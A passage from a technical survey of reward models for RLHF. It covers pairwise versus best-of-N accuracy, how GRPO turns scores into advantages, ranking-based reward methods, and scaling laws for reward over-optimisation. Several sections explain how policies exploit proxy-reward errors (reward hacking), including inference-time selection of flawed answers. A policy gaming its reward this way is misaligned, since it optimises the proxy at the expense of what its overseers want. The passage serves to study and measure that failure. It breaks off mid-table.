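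High best-of-N accuracy is harder to achieve than high pairwise accuracy, because the scorer must rank the best answer above every rival. If a scorer gets 80 percent of pairs right and its errors are independent, it picks the best of four answers 0.8³, or 51 percent, of the time. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on both pairs and lists with one winner and at least two losers. For helpfulness, GPT-4o got 81.5 percent of pairs and 63.9 percent of lists right. For harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 66.1 percent of pairs and 29.9 percent of lists right. List accuracy was also a better predictor than pairwise accuracy of how well a reward model selected answers on other benchmarks.

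If there are no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. In the earlier comparison on MR²Bench-Video, Qwen3-VL-32B had a τ of 0.592 and the scorer built by Yang and colleagues had 0.550, but their pairwise accuracies were almost equal, at 77.8 and 77.4 percent. The formula gives a τ of about 0.55 for both. Qwen's reported τ may be higher because its ranking came from counting wins in six comparisons, which can produce ties, and common versions of τ penalise ties less than wrong orders. Qwen's full rankings were therefore probably only slightly better, if at all.

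How a benchmark is labelled also affects what its scores mean. For MR²Bench-Image, Yang and colleagues took 240 prompts from real conversations about images, with 80 each for general questions, safety and visual reasoning. Eight models answered every prompt, and people ranked all eight answers. The four-answer test uses four of those answers, chosen at random.

MR²Bench-Video draws on 19 models' answers to 497 questions about videos. The team used about 94,000 judgements from 1,116 crowdworkers, who compared two answers at a time. Nineteen answers form 171 pairs per question, or about 85,000 in total, so each pair got little more than one judgement on average. The judgements sometimes formed loops, and the team removed 22 percent of the comparisons to get consistent rankings. It then kept 495 questions with four answers each.

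Some of the labels are probably wrong because each pair received so few judgements. The best model in the team's tests, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the top video answer only 52.5 percent of the time, and label errors may account for part of the shortfall. A difference of one or two points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one scorer is better than another.

### Does higher accuracy lead to a better policy?

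*RewardBench 2* (2025), which covers text reward models in several domains, found that benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N performance well. High accuracy was necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results, which also depended on the training setup. The paper therefore advises developers to reuse a top model's training recipe in their own setup instead of just adopting the model.

One reason for the difference is that a benchmark's answers may differ from those the reward model scores during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the latter are only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Accuracy on other models' answers may therefore be misleading. MR²Bench-Image, for instance, mixes answers from GPT-5 with answers from the much weaker LLaVA-7B, while four samples from one policy may be much closer in quality. A developer should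 also have people compare some of the policy's own answers.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In basic policy-gradient training, the average update for a prompt is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \big\|\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \text{std}(r)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. The standard deviation of the scores limits the size of the update. If one scorer's outputs are all a tenth as large as another's, both have the same accuracy, but the first produces updates a tenth as large. A very accurate scorer can therefore teach the policy slowly if it gives all the policy's answers nearly the same score. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes this difference in scale.

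Pairwise accuracy can also hide rare errors. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a flaw that makes the scorer rate it very highly. A random pair includes such an answer only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the flaw can lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and best-of-N would choose it. Reinforcement learning can make such answers more common each time it rewards them.

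A more direct test is to optimise against the scorer a little and examine the result. The policy generates several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, the scorer picks the best, and people or a stronger judge compare its picks with randomly chosen answers. The developer then repeats this with more answers per prompt. If the scores of the picks keep rising but their quality doesn't, the policy will probably learn to exploit the scorer's errors during training.

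Zhou and colleagues note that these tests need outside judgements and that developers must repeat the tests as the policy or reward model changes. The tests therefore take more work than a fixed benchmark, but they check the scorer on the answers it will score in training. For a joint scorer, they should also use groups of answers as large as those in training.

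## Turning scores into a training signal for a reasoning model

A scorer can pass the tests for order, replacement and accuracy and still train a policy badly, because GRPO converts the scores into advantages and loses some of their information.

### What GRPO keeps

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who developed the training method RRC (ranking-based reward construction), state that better answers should receive higher rewards and that the gap between two rewards should be proportional to the gap in quality.

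GRPO needs nothing more than that. Suppose each score r is the true quality q multiplied by a positive number b, plus a constant d. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(b q_i + d) - (b\bar q + d)}{b\,\text{std}(q)} = \frac{q_i - \bar q}{\text{std}(q)}$$

where q̄ is the group's average quality. Both b and d cancel, so they can differ from one prompt to the next. Scores that are comparable only within a group are therefore enough for GRPO.

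It's less clear how much the gaps between scores matter. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards them and keeps only the ranking. The best candidate gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets -2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. GPT-5 compared answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way with those from a GRPO policy at the same training step. It preferred the ranked policy's answers in 46 to 61 percent of comparisons, and usually in more than half. The ranked policy also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps.

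Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight candidates, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that their policy moves away from the reference policy faster. A comparison at equal KL divergence would be fairer than one at an equal number of steps. Still, discarding the gaps between scores did no obvious harm, so those gaps may be too noisy in a learned reward to help much.

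### What scores within a group can't show

As with GRRM's four English translations, at least one answer in a group of bad ones still gets a positive advantage unless all the scores are equal. Suppose three wrong answers score -1.0 and a fourth, also wrong, scores -0.6. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that this is common early in training and on hard tasks, when most attempts fail. Rewarding the less bad answer can help if it is a step towards a good one, but the policy gets the same signal when it isn't.

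Minor parts of the reward can also dominate the training signal. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, so only extras such as length or format affect the advantages. If four wrong answers earn brevity bonuses of 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, -0.45 and -1.34, which strongly pushes the policy towards short wrong answers.

Scores of this kind can't be used to choose between prompts either. If the score is the number of other candidates an answer beats, the best of four answers scores 3 whether it is excellent or useless. A developer who keeps every answer that scores 3 gets about one answer per prompt and can't tell which prompts the policy handles well.

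### Why the probability of a verdict is a poor reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every candidate, but a generative judge that compares two answers writes only a verdict. One common solution uses the probability of the verdict token. The policy writes one reference answer, always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares each candidate with it. The candidate's reward is the probability that the judge gives that candidate's letter as its verdict.

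This works badly if the judge reasons first, because the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the judge reaches the letter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in a judge that writes out its reasoning and then rates one answer at a time. Only 11.7 percent of its probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, while 42.3 percent were below 0.1 and 46.0 percent were above 0.9.

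Suppose four candidates get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02. Their advantages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.55 and -1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the last answer but learns almost nothing about how the other three differ. The problem resembles the score saturation that Yang, Cheng and colleagues found in judges that score one translation at a time.

The loss is visible in training results. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a generative judge and a discriminative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter model, using the same preference labels. The generative judge was much better at ranking answers, but the policy trained on its verdict probabilities did only slightly better, winning 31.4 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, a test of chat answers, against 30.5 percent for the policy trained with the discriminative model.

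### Counting wins

RRC uses the verdicts themselves. In its simpler version, the judge compares every pair in the group, and each candidate's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \succ j\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers candidate i to candidate j and 0 otherwise. The scaling factor α is set to 0.1. The software randomises the order of the two answers in each comparison.

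In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator without that precaution. They used win rates from a judge that favoured the first image it was shown, and the software always put the earlier sample first. The average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although sampling order has nothing to do with quality.

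When the policy writes out its reasoning, RRC adds 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. In a group of eight, a candidate can earn at most 0.7 from wins, so a correctly formatted answer that loses every comparison outscores a badly formatted one that wins them all. If wins were the only reward, GRPO would cancel α. Wang, Zhu and colleagues may therefore have found a drop in performance when α exceeded 1 because it changed the balance between the rewards for quality and format.

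Win counts reflect the order of the candidates better than the gaps in quality between them. If the verdicts are consistent, four candidates always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are nearly equal or very different.

RRC's other version compares each candidate with a fixed set of anchors, answers that a reference policy generated before training. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the candidate beats. Two similar candidates can now get the same reward, and a much worse one can get a far lower reward. Anchors also help when every candidate in a group is bad. If they all lose to every anchor, all the rewards are zero and GRPO makes no change. But a policy that improves enough to beat every anchor also stops getting a signal.

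*RRC* presents anchors as the version that needs less compute, but they reduce the number of comparisons only if there are fewer than (m - 1)/2 anchors for m candidates. Its main experiments use eight candidates and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons per prompt, while comparing all pairs takes 28. With 16 candidates and the same eight anchors, it's 128 against 120. The reported training time is still shorter with anchors, at 10.6 hours against 13.2, so something other than the number of comparisons must explain the difference. *IRPM* (2026) avoids the quadratic growth in comparisons by training a generative judge to score answers one at a time.

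### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Because a judge's verdicts vary from run to run, RRC can sample each one several times and take the majority, though majority verdicts can still contradict one another.

Suppose the judge compares each pair of four candidates eight times. A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. D loses to A by 8 to 0, to B by 7 to 1 and to C by 6 to 2. A, B and C form a cycle, and each beats two other candidates, so counting pairwise wins leaves them tied.

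RRC repairs such cycles with a method based on the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. D comes last in any case. For the other three, the order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, C, A, B contradicts 10, and B, C, A contradicts 12. The remaining three orders contradict at least 12, so the rule picks A, B, C.

Checking every order takes too long for large groups, so RRC uses a faster approximation. It accepts the verdicts with the widest margins first and skips any that would create a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C, and then rejects C's narrow win over A.

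*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also removes cycles but treats the rejected verdict differently. It builds an order by moving candidates with no losses to the front and candidates with no wins to the back. If neither kind is left, it takes the candidate with the largest surplus of wins over losses. It then deletes every verdict that contradicts the order, and each candidate's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

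The method uses only the winner of each pair, not the vote counts. In the example, A, B and C each have one win and one loss among themselves, so which verdict the method deletes is arbitrary. The table shows the result if the method deletes C's win over A. It also includes an invented result for eight anchors, with each candidate's advantage in brackets.

| Candidate | Plain wins | Wins after RRC's repair | Wins minus losses after deletion | Anchors beaten |
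|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0.58) | 3 (1.34) | 2 (1.07) | 7 (0.85) |
| B | 2 (0.58) | 2 (0.45) | 1 (0.53) | 6 (0.43) |
| C | 2 (0.58) | 1 (-0.45) | 0 (0.00) | 6 (0.43) |
| D | 0 (-1.73) | 0 (-1.34) | -3 (-1.60) | 1 (-1.71) |

RRC's repair turns C's advantage from positive to negative because its final ranking counts A as having beaten C. Deleting the disputed verdict instead leaves C's advantage at zero. That verdict was only 5 to 3, and a judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven 73 percent of the time, so deleting such a verdict seems safer than reversing it.

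Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained policies and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The policies scored 52.9 percent with deletion, 51.6 with no repair, and 51.0 with the most contradictory verdicts reversed. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations of about one point, so the differences are small. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that leaving out their own repair lowered AlpacaEval2 results by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

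Large gains from repairing cycles would be surprising, since cycles are fairly rare in small groups. Liu and colleagues found at least one cycle in 5.0 percent of groups of four with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and in 8.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge choosing at random would produce at least one in 62.5 percent. Repair should matter more in groups of eight, which have 56 trios that could form a cycle, compared with 4 in a group of four.

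A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate. One prompt change lowered the cycle rate of the judge Qwen3-32B from 6.7 to 2.3 percent, but also lowered its accuracy from 85.7 to 76.8 percent. The likely reason is that the judge declared more ties, which can't form cycles.

### What RRC gained

For the main experiments, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models on 40,500 human preferences. The generative judges also learned from the annotators' written reasons. The policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained with GRPO to reason before answering. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

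| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised start only) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Discriminative reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins in the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins in the group, eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 hours |
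| Wins over anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

Replacing verdict probabilities with anchors and voting raised AlpacaEval2 from 35.8 to 41.3 percent and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 41.2 to 48.6 percent. On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, training on verdict probabilities lowered the policy's score by 4 points from its starting level, while the best RRC versions raised it by 1.5 to 2 points, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the drop.

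RRC makes more calls to the judge, which could explain the gains by itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving the verdict-probability method as many calls as RRC, using the 3-billion-parameter judge. It reached 32.8 percent on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1 percent with averaged probabilities, compared with 36.4 percent for plain win counts and 35.8 percent for anchors. How verdicts are converted into rewards therefore seems to matter more than the number of calls, but the table gives only one figure per method, with no range over repeated training runs.

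The reward models receive only the policy's final answers, so faulty reasoning that ends in a good answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The higher MATH-500 score shows that the policy solved more problems, but it isn't evidence that the written steps became more reliable.

A policy that answered directly, without reasoning first, also improved. Replacing verdict probabilities with anchors and voting raised its score on MATH-500 from 38.8 to 46.8 percent and on AlpacaEval2 from 32.3 to 34.8.

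### The GRPO runs of *You Only Judge Once*

RRC changes how a judge's verdicts become rewards. Yang, Ma and colleagues instead compared their multi-response scorer with a single-response scorer in GRPO. They trained Molmo2-4B for 500 steps on 50,000 open-ended prompts about images and video, with four candidate answers per prompt.

| Test of open-ended answers | Before training | Multi-response scorer | Best single-response run |
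|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate, percent) | 54.6 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal (0 to 6) | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

The policy trained with the multi-response scorer did better on all three tests than the one trained with the single-response scorer. On WildVision, it gained 5.6 points, compared with 1.2. Its performance on 24 standard benchmarks stayed about level, while the other policy got worse on several.

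The single-response result is the best of four runs. Two of the others failed badly:

| Scorer | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-response | All except the vision part | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2 |
| Single-response | LoRA, rank 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8, the most stable of the four |
| Single-response | LoRA, rank 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Only exclamation marks, whatever the input |
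| Single-response | Full fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6 to 52.1 percent |
| Single-response | Full fine-tuning | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5 percent, WildVision 53.4 |

The policy that wrote only exclamation marks scored about zero on a standard test of questions about images, compared with 86.7 for the original model. Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute the difference in stability to the comparative reward, which they say gives the policy more informative updates than independent scores do.

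The runs don't establish that, because no single-response run used the multi-response run's settings. The two that failed had a KL penalty less than half as strong. The fourth run had ten times the multi-response run's penalty and a tenth of its learning rate, so its model may have changed too little to improve. The best single-response run used LoRA, while the multi-response run trained the full language model.

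The multi-response scorer's run had the highest learning rate of the five, which would normally make training less stable, so not every difference between the runs favoured that scorer. This is some evidence for the scorer, but it comes from one run.

Accuracy could also explain the difference, since the single-response scorer was almost 11 points less accurate in the earlier comparison on Molmo2. A less accurate scorer should train a worse policy whether or not it reads the candidates together. The difference can't come from one reward being relative and the other absolute, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from both.

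Yang, Ma and colleagues also note that the multi-response scorer's average validation reward rose steadily during training, while the single-response scorer's was unstable. But these averages are weak evidence, because both scorers learned only from differences within a group. The gains on WildVision and LLaVA-Bench are better evidence, because other models judged those answers.

A fair test would use the same learning rate, KL coefficient and trainable weights for both scorers and repeat each run several times. The single-response scorer should also be about as accurate as the multi-response one.

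### Comparisons that change only the reward

Two of the studies above come closer to such a test, though they used generative judges instead of scoring heads. Each kept the judge and training setup fixed and changed only how the judge read the candidates. Liu and colleagues trained a text policy that initially scored 49.1 percent on Arena-Hard. Chang and colleagues trained an image generator and measured how often an independent scorer preferred its images to the original model's.

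| How the judge read the candidates | Text policy | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| All together, one order | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| All together, averaged over eight orders | – | 62.1 |
| Every pair | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Every pair in both orders, preferences summed | – | 66.4 |

Judging all the candidates together in one order was hardly better than judging them separately, and comparing them in pairs was better than both. This may be because much of the training signal depended on the order of the images. When Chang and colleagues reordered the eight images in a group, the judge's top choice changed in 62.5 percent of groups, and at least one advantage changed sign in 89 percent.

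Their judge also failed a version of the replacement test. They replaced one image with others that the judge ranked below all the rest, which shouldn't affect its choice among the remaining seven. But the share of groups in which the choice changed was 17.6 percentage points higher than when they used near-identical copies of a single image.

A training step took 81.2 seconds when the reward model compared every pair of answers in both orders, and 43.6 seconds when it scored all the answers together. But joint scoring gave a weaker reward, and extra training didn't make up for it. After 7.3 GPU-hours, the generator trained with joint scoring was still behind the one trained with pairwise comparisons for 4.5 GPU-hours.

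The scorer built by Yang, Ma and colleagues may be much less sensitive to order than these judges, because it was trained to score whole groups and they were not. If reordering the candidates often changes the sign of its advantages, averaging over several orders is a sensible first remedy, since that closed most of the gap between joint and pairwise reading for the image generator.

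## Predicting how far a reward model can be optimised

Researchers can estimate how much gold reward a policy will gain before over-optimisation begins, and roughly when it will begin. Most of these estimates come from experiments with a simulated gold reward.

### The 2022 experiment

Measuring the gold reward at many points along a training run would take too many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated the annotator in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and they always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

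This produced 100,000 comparisons. The team held back a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded both rewards along the way. The gold reward rose and then fell, following a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

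R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The coefficient a reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold reward, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method, so researchers have to fit them to data. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted well and did not derive them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

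The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a - 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a - b log d - b, which gives

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{\,a/b-1}$$

### From divergence to a number of samples

For best-of-N, a developer can calculate the KL divergence from N alone. Suppose all the answers a policy might give to a prompt are ranked by proxy reward, and u is the fraction that score below a given answer. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner among N answers has the density Nu^(N-1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the winner's average log density:

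$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step uses the fact that log u averages -1/N for the winner. The table gives the divergence for several values of N, along with the gold reward for an illustrative proxy with a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| N | KL divergence | d | Illustrative gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
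| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The illustrative peak is at d = 2.5, or a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The curve is very flat around the peak, so 100 samples give 94 percent of the maximum gain and 60,000 samples still give 93 percent.

The best N is much harder to predict than the best gain. If b were 0.16 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 1,400 samples to about 47,000, while the gain there would rise only from 1.25 to 1.56. A small error in b can therefore throw the estimate of N off by a factor of 30, although the curve is flat near its peak, so that mistake loses fairly little of the gain.

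The KL formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that in general the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and examines how large the gap can be. If a policy could give only two answers, each half the time, the best of 1,000 samples would almost always be the higher-scoring one. The true divergence would then be log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 5.91.

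Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

The divergence at the best-of-N peak says nothing about when to stop PPO, however. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and it also over-optimised more slowly per unit of divergence. The two methods looked more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and on that plot PPO reached the higher peak. (A KL penalty during PPO worked much like stopping early, a result that a later section examines.)

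### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. In the best-of-N experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. With reinforcement learning, the team could hold *a* constant across proxies and let only *b* fall as the proxies grew. These trends make it possible to train a few small reward models and estimate how high the gold reward would go with a larger one.

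Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the proxy's size, so Gao and colleagues offered no formula for the effect of data.

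They also tried a policy with 6 billion parameters. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This suggests that a stronger policy doesn't exploit a reward model any faster, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that two sizes are weak evidence. That paper also cites work in other settings where more capable agents reached a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones.

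The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh answers before each one. If a and b stay the same, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The extra term grows only logarithmically with the number of stages, and it can't grow forever because the formula fails at small distances. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction without testing it.

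### Why random errors alone don't explain the fall

The candidate with the highest proxy reward is likely to be good, but it's also likely to have a lucky error. This resembles picking the student with the top mark in one exam, who will probably do a little worse in the next. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both with normal distributions. For a candidate with proxy reward s, the expected gold reward is

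$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

This is a straight line in s. Its slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the noise is independent, that covariance equals the variance of X. If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.75 points of gold reward.

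The slope is smaller than 1 but never negative, so noise of this kind makes the proxy reward too high, but choosing a higher proxy reward still raises the expected gold reward. Something else must have caused the fall in gold reward seen in the experiment. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to errors the proxy makes on answers unlike its training data. If they are right, b falls in larger reward models because these models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

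The argument depends on the kind of noise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that independent errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common, can produce a very high proxy reward with no gain in gold reward. The highest-scoring answer is usually an ordinary one with a very large error in its score. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B on chatbot answers looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, but Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably depend on the quality of the answer.

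Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the consequences for best-of-N when the gold reward has a fixed minimum and maximum:

| Error in the proxy reward | Gold reward as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all answers | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, with somewhat heavier tails | Rises and levels off |
| Heavy-tailed | Can rise at first, then returns to the average for a random answer |
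| Normal, but with a wider spread for bad answers | Can end below the average for a random answer |

A small example shows how the last case works. Half of a policy's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The proxy's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero in both halves, but their standard deviation is 0.5 for good answers and 1.5 for bad ones. Among answers with a proxy reward above 1, good ones outnumber bad ones by two to one. Above 2, bad ones outnumber good ones by four to one, and above 3, by about 700 to one. Strong selection therefore picks almost only bad answers, even though the proxy is right on average for both groups.

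### Finding the limit on real answers

Gui and colleagues measured how often this happens in practice using 13 learned reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

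One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with just two samples, and by N = 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. For three others, a single random sample was better than any selection. Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of these three, lost 7.6 percentage points by N = 32.

With positive coefficients, the curves given by Gao and colleagues' formulas always rise before they fall, so they can't describe a decline that starts with the second sample. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and an immediate decline. A developer should therefore check which shape the data follow before fitting a formula to them.

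Gui and colleagues used labelled answers to do this directly. They chose a maximum N on half of the data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this maximum raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 samples. The method needs correctness labels, but only for a sample of prompts.

Results from a small pool of answers can't rule out a fall in the gold reward at larger values of N. Best-of-N with a large N depends almost entirely on answers in the top 1/N of the ranking, and a smaller pool contains hardly any of them. In one simulation, the gold reward was still rising at 512 samples, although in theory it was guaranteed to return to the average eventually.

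### Training without a separate reward model

Over-optimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, using the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores:

$$\text{score}(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

In direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model, and a smaller β lets it move further from the reference policy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to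 the one in the dataset.

For all three methods, that share rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose limit on divergence did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised the most, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO barely over-optimised. A larger model here is also a larger reward model, so this result is consistent with the weak effect of policy size found in 2022.

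Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as their formula. The results therefore confirm that the curve rises and then falls, but not that the formula needs a logarithm.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which depends only on answers in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimises the loss, including one that gives them 5 percent each and gives C, which nobody has judged, 90 percent. Real datasets leave nearly all possible answers unjudged, so a policy can move towards bad ones without raising its loss.

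### How much data supports how much optimisation

The 2022 formulas don't include the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add it with a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of K, the gain Δ over the reference policy satisfies

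$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M. For K, it uses a standard inequality relating the average of any quantity f under two distributions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[f] \le D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_{Q}[e^{f}]$$

P is the optimised policy and Q the reference policy. For any positive number t, let f be t times the amount by which an answer's gold reward exceeds the average. The reference policy selects answers independently of their rewards, so if the rewards are normally distributed, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

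The proof derives the limit that depends on M by counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt. On average, there are at most 2pM of these, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, even when some labels are wrong.

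Because of the logarithm, the limit rises slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

To test the dependence on M, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each size of proxy on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the highest gold reward each reached with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They then used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well different functions of M fitted those peaks.

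| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
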